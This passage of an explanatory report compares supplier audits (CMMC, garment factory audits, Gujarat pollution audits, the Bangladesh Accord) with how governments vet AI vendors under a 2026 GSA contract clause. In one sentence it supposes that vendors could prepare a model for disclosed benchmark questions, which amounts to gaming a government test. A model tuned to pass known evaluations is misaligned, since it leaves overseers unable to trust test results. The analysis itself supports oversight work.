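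According to Schoemaker, the department also began to grade its confidence in each supplier's security. Confidence was low if the supplier had assessed itself, medium if officials had reviewed its security plan and interviewed it, and high if they had validated the plan on site. An AI buyer could grade a developer's safety evidence the same way. A senior official could then see at a glance that a confident statement in a system card may rest only on the developer's own account.

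### Outside certification

The US Department of Defense wanted more than grades, so in 2020 it announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which private assessors would certify suppliers before they won contracts. Suppliers complained about the burden, and the department cut the number that would need an outside audit from 221,286 to 78,085, focusing on those with sensitive information. Schoemaker reports official estimates of about $37,000 a year for a company that needed outside certification and $14,300 for one that assessed itself. These figures did not include the cost of the security measures.

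A supplier has to pay for those measures whether or not anyone checks them. So a company that says it can't afford a certification audit may really be objecting to the security standard it has already promised to meet.

The assessor organisations also had to satisfy 12 requirements before they could certify anyone. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third Party Organizations* (2025) concludes that the department did not implement this process effectively. The auditors examined the files of 11 of the 48 organisations authorised by September 2023. Two had been authorised without a signed agreement and code of conduct, ExecutiveGov reports. The missing documents don't prove that either organisation did bad work, but the code was supposed to prevent conflicts of interest and other misconduct.

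There were also too few assessors. Mondaq's *More CMMC concerns highlighted in the new GAO report* counts 92 authorised assessor organisations in December 2025 and reports that GAO had warned of insufficient capacity and of small companies leaving the defence market. The Cyber AB (2026), which accredits the assessor organisations, told the government that by August 2026 there were more than 110 and that they had certified about 2,000 contractors. About 80,000 companies were expected to need a certificate, so only about one in forty had one. Because a certificate lasts three years, each organisation would eventually have had to complete around 240 assessments a year.

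Outside certification was due to become a general requirement on 10 November 2026, but the department suspended it on 13 July. In a press release, it blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and said that CMMC was driving innovative companies out of the defence industry (Department of War, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also acknowledged that there were too few assessors to meet the deadline (Department of War, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). A second memo told officials to remove the certification terms from tenders and existing contracts, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026).

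Contractors still have to protect the data. In the meantime, the department relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government assessments, so it has largely returned to the method that failed in 2019. The department asked the industry for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. Davies told a conference that over half supported the pause (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). This is unsurprising, since many respondents would have had to pay for certification. In late October the department's review group outlined short- and medium-term steps for the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

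Davies's better argument against CMMC is that an assessment captures a company's security on one day, while attackers keep changing their methods. The argument is even stronger for AI models, which change too often for a three-year certificate to mean much. The sensible response would be to check more often, or whenever the model changes significantly, rather than return to trusting the supplier.

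The Cyber AB argues that self-assessment is a proven failure. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but it also acknowledges that when it had to meet the same security standard, its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the later outside ones. One reason, it suggests, is that security staff who report a weakness to their managers may seem to be admitting poor work. A developer's safety team could feel the same pressure shortly before a product launch.

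Some of CMMC's practical difficulties would be smaller for frontier AI. The department had to find assessors for tens of thousands of companies, many of them small, whereas only a handful of developers make the most capable models, and they can afford an audit. But CMMC assessors could check a contractor's network against 110 written controls, and no equally settled list exists for frontier models. Schoemaker recommends matching the amount of checking to the system's risk and using private auditors to make up for missing government expertise, while leaving the final decision to the government.

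### When an attestation is false

With outside certification suspended, the main deterrent to a dishonest attestation is the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid by the US government can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. An employee or anyone else who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The government doesn't have to find the fraud itself, which is a great advantage when the evidence is inside the company.

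For example, MorseCorp, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a security score of 104 to the department in January 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that the correct score was −142. The company did not correct the record until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle a case that a whistleblower had started.

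Other settlements have been of similar size. The rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 after its former head of cybersecurity sued, and Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in 2024. The government recovered $52 million in cybersecurity cases in its last full fiscal year, according to *The November 2026 Deadline Is Real* (2026), a newsletter for contractors from Pacific CMMC Intelligence. These sums could hurt a small supplier but would matter little to a leading AI developer. Because most cases depend on an insider coming forward, nobody knows how many false attestations go unnoticed.

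The MorseCorp case was fairly easy to prove because the company had reported a number. If a developer attests only that it "takes safety seriously", a court can't easily find the statement false. An agency should ask for facts, such as which version the developer tested, on what date, for which dangerous capabilities, and with what results. It should also get the developer to sign, because a reseller that honestly repeats a developer's false statement has not lied, although the developer may still be liable for causing the false claim.

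The government can also weaken its own case by paying a supplier in full when it knows the supplier is breaking a requirement. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the US Supreme Court held that a supplier is liable for a false statement only if the statement was material, meaning that it mattered to the government's decision to pay. Full payment despite a known breach is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that knowingly accepts a model without the promised safety tests may therefore find it very hard to recover money over those tests.

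## Why have supplier audits missed serious abuses?

After American defence contractors overstated their own security, the Defense Department brought in outside assessors. Clothing brands had also turned to outsiders in the 1990s, after journalists and unions exposed sweatshops among their suppliers. The brands wrote codes of conduct and paid auditing firms to check factories against them. In a typical "social audit", one or more auditors spend a day or two at a factory, walking through the building, reading payroll records and interviewing some of the workers. Some of the faults researchers have found in these audits may also affect outside evaluators of AI models.

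### Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza

On 20 August 2012, the Italian company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a labour standard that covers health and safety among other areas. Three weeks later the factory burned down and more than 250 workers died. *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*, published by Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of unions and labour groups, calls it the worst industrial fire in Pakistan's history. The windows had bars and only one exit was open, according to a New York Times report summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of arson, which no auditor could have foreseen, but anyone checking fire safety should notice whether hundreds of people can get out of a building.

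RINA maintains that the factory met the standard when it was audited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions then changed. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked there for five years, told Clean Clothes Campaign that managers put up fire extinguishers only on the days auditors came. Both accounts could be true if the factory complied only during audits. The barred windows are harder to explain this way, because an owner is unlikely to remove the bars for a day.

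Several organisations shared responsibility for the certificate. Social Accountability International wrote the standard, its sister organisation accredited RINA, RINA issued the certificate, and a RINA subcontractor carried out the audit. The factory's main customer, the German discount retailer KiK, had also commissioned audits. In a statement published in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK said an independent company had audited the factory four times, until no fire safety findings remained. The last of these audits was in December 2011. The factory may have improved between visits, but its managers may also have learned what the auditors looked for.

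Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka in Bangladesh that housed five clothing factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing 1,134 people. The German inspection company TÜV Rheinland had audited one of the factories for a member of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, an audit programme used by European retailers. TÜV Rheinland says nobody asked it to inspect the building's structure, but its report described the construction quality as good, according to ECCHR's *More for show than safety*. A buyer reading the report could easily have believed that someone had checked the structure.

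The auditors also missed abuses they were supposed to look for. ECCHR lists child labour, discrimination against women, forced overtime and the absence of trade unions. Another inspection company, Bureau Veritas, audited a different factory in the building and overlooked several obvious building violations, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Figleaf for Fashion*. A wider audit would therefore have helped at Rana Plaza only if the auditors had done it better than the narrow one.

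These disasters led to new safety programmes in Bangladesh, but auditors elsewhere have continued to miss abuses. *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (Canning, 2025) describes three recent cases, including Hong Seng Knitting, a Thai company that used an illegal scheme to avoid paying workers the wages it owed them. Canning wrote the report for a group that campaigns for binding agreements with workers' organisations, and the cases were chosen as examples of failed audits. Researchers have had to check auditors' work or compare thousands of audits to find out how often audits fail and why.

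### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence comes from pollution audits, not labour audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants likely to pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit from a firm that they choose and pay. The rules required auditors to have relevant degrees, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off a firm that cheated. Yet *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed the scheme's results were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (less than $500 at the time), but properly measuring the pollution from a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

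The researchers worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants. For 2009 and 2010, they randomly selected about half the plants and randomly assigned each one an auditor. The remaining plants kept hiring their own. The researchers paid the assigned auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to recheck a random fifth of these auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers paid the more accurate half of the assigned auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

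Where plants hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the engineers' rechecks found that 59% did. The false readings tended to fall just under the limit. Auditors placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while the engineers found 19% there. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

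The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Firms that audited plants under both arrangements at the same time reported more honestly when the plant wasn't paying them. Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, especially the dirtiest ones, which had the most to lose from accurate reports.

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, rechecks and accuracy bonuses together, so they can't say how much each contributed. The package also didn't end false reporting, as auditors under the new arrangement still placed 39% of plants just below the particle limit, while rechecks put 14% there. Honest reports probably did more to reduce pollution because the regulator was unusually willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants.

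Gujarat eventually changed its scheme because of these findings, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). National rules published by India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also call for random assignment of auditors, but leave the method of payment to later guidelines. The rules also allow a company to assign an auditor to its own project, so it isn't clear how many assignments will be random.

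Who pays the auditor also seems to matter in clothing and electronics factories, though the measured effect is smaller. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits by one large auditing company at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory so that differences between factories would not distort the results. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations, but about 0.6 fewer when the supplier or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit.

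The true effect of payment may be larger. All the data came from one auditing company, so a factory that switched to a more lenient competitor would have disappeared from the data. Nobody rechecked the factories, so the study measures only what auditors recorded, not how much they missed.

### The people who carry out the audit

Short and colleagues also found that the number of violations recorded depends on who conducts the audit. Teams recorded about 4% fewer violations if one of their members had audited the factory before, perhaps because that person had become friendly with the managers or kept looking for the same problems. More experienced teams recorded more violations, though each additional year of experience added less. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses in auditing skills recorded about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two.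 Postgraduate degrees made no clear difference.

All-female audit teams recorded about 6% more violations than all-male ones, and mixed teams 7% more. Auditors told the researchers that many factories have mostly female workers and male managers, and that the workers talk more openly to women. The auditing company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so these comparisons are fairly credible. But the effects are small, and a brand that chose its audit teams on this basis could still miss a serious hazard such as a locked exit.

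Auditors who are independent of the factory can still be careless. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, reports that a global clothing brand's own employees recorded more violations at suppliers than outside auditors did. In a chapter written with Short and Toffel, she distinguishes between auditors who cover up for a factory and those who skimp on the work to save money. An outside firm may have less reason to cover up, but it can skimp more easily because nobody from the brand is watching. The brand's outside auditors did better work when its own staff audited other factories in the same market, or when it rotated auditing firms. These findings give a government reason to keep some qualified inspectors of its own, even if it contracts out most of the work.

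### Announced visits and checklists

Factories often get several weeks' notice of an audit, which gives them time to unlock doors, tell workers what to say and keep underage workers at home. Managers interviewed by Short and colleagues said a good auditor can detect child labour even when no children are present. But the deception seems to be common. Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) reports that workers at most of the sites in its recent investigations described how employers or recruiters had hidden possible violations. Transparentem investigates abuse, so its sites may be worse than average.

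Making audits unannounced may not help much. In the data from Short and colleagues, unannounced audits found on average only 0.2 more violations than announced ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A surprise visit can catch a door that managers normally keep locked, but it is less likely to expose a forged payroll and doesn't help at all with dangers outside the audit's scope. Gujarat's auditors scheduled their visits in advance under both the old and new arrangements, but under the new one they knew that an engineer might turn up unannounced later and expose a false reading.

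Checklists can also hide how serious a violation is. The auditing company's staff recorded each item as a violation or not. Of the 28 health and safety items, eight were about toilets, five about fire safety and seven about preparation for emergencies. Those seven included one item on blocked or locked exits and one on first-aid supplies. A brand that only counts violations would treat a locked exit and an empty first-aid box as equally serious, even though due diligence ranks harms by severity.

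An auditor can quickly see whether an aisle has floor markings, but intimidation and sexual harassment usually leave no visible evidence. Workers may be afraid to report them inside the factory, particularly if a manager chose the interviewees. Short and colleagues had to leave the right to organise out of their analysis because auditors did not apply it in the same way everywhere. *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?* (Riles, 2021), a review of a book by the Cornell University labour scholar Sarosh Kuruvilla, also reports that brands' audits fail to look properly for violations of union rights.

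Remote audits may make these problems worse. Palmarozzo found that auditors checking companies against management standards recorded fewer violations when they worked remotely, possibly because it was harder to get the information needed to document them.

### False records and hidden workshops

Auditors can't watch a factory for a month, so they rely on time sheets and payrolls to judge hours and wages. A factory can show them a second set of books with shorter hours and legal overtime pay. Kuruvilla's team at Cornell examined 40,458 audits from 13 countries over seven years, using data shared by clothing companies, suppliers and other groups. About 45% of the audits relied on false or otherwise unreliable information, according to The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*. In China and India, which accounted for 31,652 of the audits, more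 than half did.

The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones, so a brand that rewards good scores may be sending orders to the factories that lie most successfully. The researchers signed confidentiality agreements to get the data, so outsiders can't easily check their work, but the companies had little reason to help them exaggerate the problem.

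Some factories pay experts to help them pass audits. In China, Kuruvilla found coaches who do this even when a factory's working conditions do not meet the brand's code. The South China Morning Post's *Bribes, fake factories and forged documents* describes a cottage industry of such consultants and attributes it partly to quick, one-off inspections and Western demand for cheap goods.

Audits also miss abuses when suppliers subcontract work. Auditors generally don't visit subcontractors, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry*. A supplier can therefore show auditors a compliant factory and send the rest of the order to a workshop they don't know about. In November 2012, a fire killed at least 112 workers at the Tazreen clothing factory near Dhaka. Walmart said afterwards that a supplier had sent work there without its permission. Stricter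 audits of the main factory could give suppliers more reason to send difficult work elsewhere.

### Orders that conflict with the code

A brand's buying habits, which the OECD wants companies to review, can also push factories into deceiving auditors. Suppose a factory can sew 10,000 shirts a week within legal working hours, and a brand orders 13,000 for the end of the week. The manager can refuse and perhaps lose the customer, make people work illegal overtime, or send 3,000 shirts to a subcontractor. A manager who chooses overtime then has a strong reason to show the brand's auditor false time sheets. A low price has a similar effect because the factory has to cut spending, often on wages or maintenance.

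The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's article explains that brands enforce price, volume, delivery dates and quality through their contracts, but treat codes of conduct and audits as outside the contract. According to Riles, Kuruvilla found that brands' compliance departments also tend to be underfunded and separate from purchasing departments, with little influence over which suppliers get orders. Kuruvilla also found that a good audit score did not predict how well a supplier complied with the code.

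Audits work better when the results affect a supplier's orders. Amengual and Distelhorst (2020), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards*, studied more than 1,000 factories that supplied the clothing company Gap between 2010 and 2019. They compared factories that narrowly failed an audit with factories that narrowly passed, since these were probably similar in other ways. Failing led factories to improve when they risked losing orders as a result. Palmarozzo adds that suppliers were more likely to fix violations when the brand bought a larger share of their output and had other suppliers to choose from. A small customer without alternatives should therefore expect much less from an audit, however good it is.

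### What a clean audit is worth

Even a fairly good audit can leave substantial doubt about the factories that pass. Suppose 200 of 1,000 factories (20%) have a grave violation, and auditors visit them all, catch half of those with violations and never raise a false alarm. They report 100 factories and pass the other 900. Of those 900, 100 have a grave violation, or about 11%.

In general, if a share *p* of factories have a violation and auditors find a share *d* of the violations, the chance that a factory with a clean audit has one is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). If the auditors in this example found 90% of the violations, the chance would fall to 2.4%. If they found only 10%, it would be 18.4%, so the brand would have learned almost nothing beyond the 20% rate for all factories.

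Real audits can be almost uninformative. In Gujarat, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of them exceeded the particle limit, when about 59% did. Even if all 7 plants reported in every 100 were over the limit, 52 of the other 93 were too. A plant with a clean audit therefore had at least a 56% chance of being over the limit, compared with 59% for a plant picked at random.

Repeating an audit helps only if the next auditor can find what the last one missed. If each audit had an independent 50% chance of finding a violation, four clean audits in a row would reduce the chance of a grave violation in the imaginary example from 20% to about 1.5%. But if half of the grave violations were of a kind these audits never catch, such as a weak building that no auditor has the job of inspecting, the chance would be 11% after four clean audits and still 11% after forty. Ali Enterprises had been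 through four audits for KiK and another for its certificate.

A clean audit can do harm if it makes a buyer less careful. KiK said it had placed its orders in good faith, partly because of the audits and the certificate. A buyer that knew a one-in-nine risk remained might have sent its own engineer.

### The Bangladesh Accord

After Rana Plaza, clothing brands and trade unions tried a very different system. In May 2013 they signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding agreement that eventually covered more than 200 companies and about 1,600 factories. According to Short and colleagues, the brands committed to spending hundreds of millions of dollars on repairs.

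The Accord avoided several problems with ordinary audits. Its own engineers inspected buildings for structural, electrical and fire hazards, and the brands funded the inspections, so factories could not choose a lenient inspector. The Accord published each factory's results and repair schedule. Brands had to help make the repairs affordable and stop buying from factories that refused to make them, so factories could no longer put their orders ahead of safety.

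Cracks appeared in the Rana Plaza building the day before it collapsed, and managers ordered people back to work. The workers knew about a danger that the auditors had missed, but had no safe way to act on it. The Accord later let workers complain confidentially and refuse to enter a building they believed was unsafe.

Unions could also take a brand to arbitration if it did not keep its promises. They brought two cases and settled both. In one, the brand agreed in 2018 to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs. Under an ordinary code of conduct, unions have no contract with the brand and can do little except embarrass it.

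By the Accord's own count, factories completed more than 90% of the repairs its first inspections called for. An engineer can confirm that a fire door exists, so the repair count is better evidence than most audit scores, but it doesn't measure lives saved. Nobody randomly chose which factories to cover, and other things changed at the same time, including Bangladeshi law and foreign attention. A second group of brands also ran its own safety programme. The Accord probably made factories much safer, but it isn't possible to say exactly how much of the improvement it caused.

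The Accord's inspection programme did not include boilers. In July 2017, a boiler exploded at the Multifabs factory near Dhaka, which the Accord had inspected, and killed 13 people. More than 40 of the problems the Accord had found there remained in August 2016, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Failing workers by design*. TÜV Rheinland also audited the factory and never mentioned those findings, although the Accord had published them. The Accord began a trial of boiler inspections after the explosion.

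The Accord's success would also be hard to repeat everywhere. Clothing made up 81% of Bangladesh's exports in 2016, so foreign brands acting together had a great deal of leverage. The programme concentrated on buildings and fire safety, for which engineers have settled standards, and did much less about low pay. Human Rights Watch's *Decade After Rana Plaza, Safety Flaws Persist* (2023) recommends that firms offering social audits disclose the limits of their services and publish an accurate comparison with the Accord, which would at least show buyers what those audits lack.

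### Workers as inspectors

The group of brands outside the Accord, which included Walmart, Costco and Target, called itself the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Unions could not enforce its promises as they could the Accord's. But the Alliance agreed to an experiment, described in Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many factories had largely ignored it. The Alliance enforced the law at a randomly chosen half of 84 supplier factories, which together employed nearly 92,000 people. It gave committee members a little training, then monitored the factories for six months through reports, phone calls and visits.

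The committees met more often and carried out more risk assessments. After three to four months, factories under enforcement scored 0.16 standard deviations higher than the others on a set of observed safety measures, a small improvement. In the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by about 15%. Official injury registers showed slightly more injuries, mostly minor ones, but Boudreau interprets this as better reporting. A buyer that rewarded low injury counts could therefore penalize factories for reporting injuries more fully.

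Boudreau found no sign that the factories cut wages or jobs to pay for these improvements, or that they became less productive. But badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers' job satisfaction fell. About four to five months after the second visit, the factories were still complying better with the law, but the difference in physical safety was no longer statistically significant. The study was also too small to measure deaths or severe injuries, the outcomes that matter most after Rana Plaza. The Alliance helped fund the research but had no right to review or block it.

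Committees are a modest form of worker involvement, since managers sit on them too. Kuruvilla's team reports that compliance with labour and safety laws rises significantly when workers can bargain with managers over conditions. That result is promising but harder to interpret than Boudreau's, because factories that accept a union may already have been better employers. Worker-led monitoring, such as Electronics Watch's, avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't depend on factory managers to set it up.

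## What do governments now require of AI vendors?

Since 19 October 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts used across the federal government, has had to include a specific clause (GSAR 552.239-7001) in new contracts for large language models. The clause gives the government the right to stop using a model at any time and the right to test it, and sets deadlines for reporting problems to the government. Clothing brands often lacked comparable terms or kept them outside the contract. But GSA wrote the clause mainly to protect government data, and it does little to reveal how a developer trained, tested or secured its model.

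### The March draft

GSA released the first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 6 March 2026. The draft, which GSA later narrowed, would have applied to contracts for AI capabilities of any kind. Vendors could have used only American systems, with no components that a non-US entity had made or controlled. Read literally, that rule could have excluded an American model that relied on foreign open-source software.

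The draft also required vendors to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose". A system could not refuse a request because of the vendor's or developer's own discretionary policies, although GSA added that nobody would have to retrain a model. A developer whose usage policy banned mass surveillance, for example, could not have relied on that policy to make the service refuse an agency's lawful surveillance request. A refusal that the OECD's guidance might call for could therefore have breached the contract. The law firm Burr & Forman, in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, notes that the draft followed the government's public break with Anthropic.

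In another respect, the March draft was better for due diligence than the final clause. It made the contractor responsible for every "service provider", meaning any organisation that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI system, whether or not it was a subcontractor. A reseller would therefore have been responsible for the developer's compliance, even with a cloud provider between them. It would also have had to give 30 days' notice before adding or materially changing a service provider.

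### What industry changed

Contractors objected strongly, and GSA published a rewritten version on 17 June. It changed the title from safeguarding AI systems to safeguarding data within large language models. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA also dropped the broad licence, let vendors withhold trade secrets from the documents they had to give the government, capped what vendors could owe when an agency removed their system, and required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause.

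GSA's June draft replaced the ban on foreign AI with a risk-based test (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Its requirements still covered developers with no direct government contract. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes four supply-chain roles, each with its own flow-down terms. The draft gave developers duties because they developed the model, and cloud providers duties because they operated it.

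GSA took comments until 4 August, according to its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), and received more than 75 over the summer. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complains of unclear scope and a departure from commercial practice. The coalition represents companies that sell to the government, so it has an interest in fewer special terms. But a vendor that must build a separate service for the government may charge more or decide not to sell to the government, which would leave it with even fewer developers to choose from.

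Flow-down terms are also hard to apply to open-source models. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download may have no contract with the people who use it, so a contractor can't make it accept the terms. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, asked GSA to exempt open-source developers from flow-down and wanted the government to disclose its benchmarks, the standard sets of questions it would use to test models. Disclosure would let vendors check whether the tests were fair, but also let them prepare a model for those particular questions, as factories prepare for an announced audit.

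*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), published by the news site FedScoop, reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had major objections. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes Nvidia's Bruce Andrews, who argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This makes sense for privacy, because a company that never sees the government's data can't leak it. It makes much less sense for dangerous capabilities, which arise when the developer trains the model. Nvidia also publishes open models, so it benefits from a rule that exempts their developers.

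GSA largely adopted Nvidia's approach. In the final clause, subcontractors have flow-down duties only if they handle government data.

The law firm Alston & Bird sorts the public comments on the June draft into six subjects: data and intellectual property, commercial practice, political bias, open-source flow-down, scope, and human oversight and incident reporting. Developers' tests for dangerous capabilities are not a separate subject, so GSA was under little pressure to add requirements about them and a lot of pressure to remove other provisions.

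### Who has to comply

The final clause covers chatbots, AI agents, document tools and similar products if a language model is a material feature and handles government data. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause is automatically removed from a contract if the contractor uses a language model only in its own internal systems. A construction company that drafts its emails with a chatbot would normally be exempt, but a company that sells a benefits agency a case-management program with a built-in model would be covered if the agency uses the model on claimants' files.

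A contractor must make its best efforts to conduct due diligence when it chooses and oversees subcontractors. "Best efforts" means that it can comply without succeeding, and GSA lets it document its efforts in several ways, including flow-down terms, written attestations from subcontractors and records of its own checks. A careless contractor might just collect a signed attestation from a cloud provider instead of asking for evidence that the provider separates government data from other customers' data. The American defence industry's experience with self-assessment suggests that signed attestations alone will miss many problems.

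This due diligence is also much narrower than what the UN Guiding Principles describe. The contractor has to find out whether a subcontractor can meet the clause, but not whether the model could harm people. It can do this without consulting people who might be affected, such as benefit claimants or data labellers.

Whether the developer has any duties depends on how the agency buys the model. If the agency buys directly from the developer, the developer is the contractor and the whole clause applies. But suppose the agency buys from a reseller, and the model runs on a cloud provider's computers, where the developer can't see what the agency types. Under the definition Wiley describes, a subcontractor is a supplier that "processes, transmits, or handles Government Data". The reseller and the cloud provider would have duties, but the developer might have none.

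Under the clause, a contractor does not have to pass on the terms about foreign control for a "fully open" model, whose developer has published its architecture, weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), code and training data. The exemption does not cover an "open-weight" model, whose developer has published the weights but not the code and data used to train it. This gives developers a small reward for openness, but developers of the most capable models generally publish neither the weights nor the training code and data.

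The clause took effect as a class deviation, which lets GSA depart from its existing regulation before it finishes writing a new one. Deviations of this type last until GSA withdraws them or makes them part of the regulation (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). Officials may add the new terms to existing contracts but must offer the contractor something appropriate in return, so an agency with a long contract may have to make a concession to get protection that a new customer has from the start.

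### When something goes wrong

A contractor has 72 hours to tell the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract, about a material violation of the clause. For example, if the contract banned using claimants' files to train a commercial model, the contractor would have to report a subcontractor that had done so. The March draft applied the same deadline to confirmed or suspected security incidents and required daily updates until the contractor had resolved them.

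The contractor must also report any change to the model that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less accurate, within seven calendar days of identifying it. It must explain what changed and why, how it evaluated the change, and what negative effects it found. This is useful because a service can get worse while keeping the same name, and the agency might otherwise notice only after claimants complain.

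But the notice period starts only when the contractor identifies the change. Suppose the developer updates a model on 1 March, and the contractor discovers on 20 March that the new version gives claimants wrong advice more often. The contractor has until 27 March to tell the agency. By then, the agency may have used the worse version for nearly four weeks. A contractor that rarely tests the service may not discover the change at all. An agency could fix this by setting a deadline for testing after each update, so that a contractor doesn't benefit from not testing.

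When a developer replaces a model completely, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new model alongside the old one. The agency should get at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that a contractor can't promise this if another company controls the retirement date. In that case, the contractor has five business days to pass on that company's notice and must make best efforts to provide the new model as soon as it becomes available.

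In Zava's example, Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a Claude model on 30 November, 61 days later. If a contractor received the notice that day and took all five business days to pass it on, the agency would have 54 days left. That is enough for a 30-day trial if the replacement is available immediately and the agency has already prepared the tests.

### Testing and suspension

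The government can run its own automated tests on the service as its employees use it, and can test for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. Testing the service itself matters because a vendor may add instructions, filters or a search tool to a model, so the finished service can behave differently from the model described in a system card. In March, GSA required contractors to provide the tools for automated testing, but it now requires only that they make best efforts to do so. The right to test is of little use to an agency that can't connect its tests to the service. Even with good access, such tests are limited in what they can find, especially for dangerous capabilities.

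Agencies can also get records of what an AI agent did. An agency could see which documents the agent looked up before recommending that a claim be refused, provided the system records them. According to Zava, GSA acknowledges that such a record is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". It can still help a claimant, because a medical report missing from the list would be a good reason to reopen the decision.

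Under the final wording, quoted by Will, the government "retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time". In the June draft, it could suspend use only until the contractor had fixed performance problems. The final wording is better for due diligence because the agency does not have to prove a fault before it stops using a model that may be hurting people. For example, it could suspend a benefits chatbot while it checks a suspicious rise in refusals, and switch it back on if the chatbot was not the cause.

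The financial penalty is much weaker. If the government terminates an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor may have to pay for removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value. On a $2 million order, that is at most $500,000, a small sum for a leading developer. The money also goes to the government, so a claimant who lost a home because of the model's mistake would have to find a remedy elsewhere.

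### What the clause leaves out

The final clause protects government data in detail. When a contract ends, the contractor must delete uploaded files, any model weights it has fine-tuned with government data, and any copies and backups. The clause also covers information that, taken together, reveals what the government is doing, even if no single record would. For example, a sudden increase in questions about one country's ports might expose a planned operation.

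Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had suggested a similar definition in July. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that she was pleased with the clearer wording, and that the Center for Democracy & Technology considered the final clause a significant improvement on the drafts. The clause probably is a significant improvement as a set of data protection terms.

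The requirements contain no comparable detail about the developer's own work. A government could reasonably want to know whether the developer had tested the model for help with biological weapons, who could access the model's weights, and what result would have stopped the release. A breach of the clause usually involves government data or the service the government receives. If thieves copied a model's weights from a developer's computers without touching government data, the developer might have no duty to tell its government customers.

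The seven-day notice has a similar gap. It covers a model that becomes less accurate or less restrained, but a model can also become more dangerous by becoming more capable. If an update made a model far more skilled at breaking into computer networks while its safeguards and accuracy stayed the same, the contractor would apparently owe no notice. Safety frameworks are designed to catch this kind of change. An agency could close the gap by also requiring notice when a developer finds that a model has or may have reached a capability threshold in the developer's safety framework.

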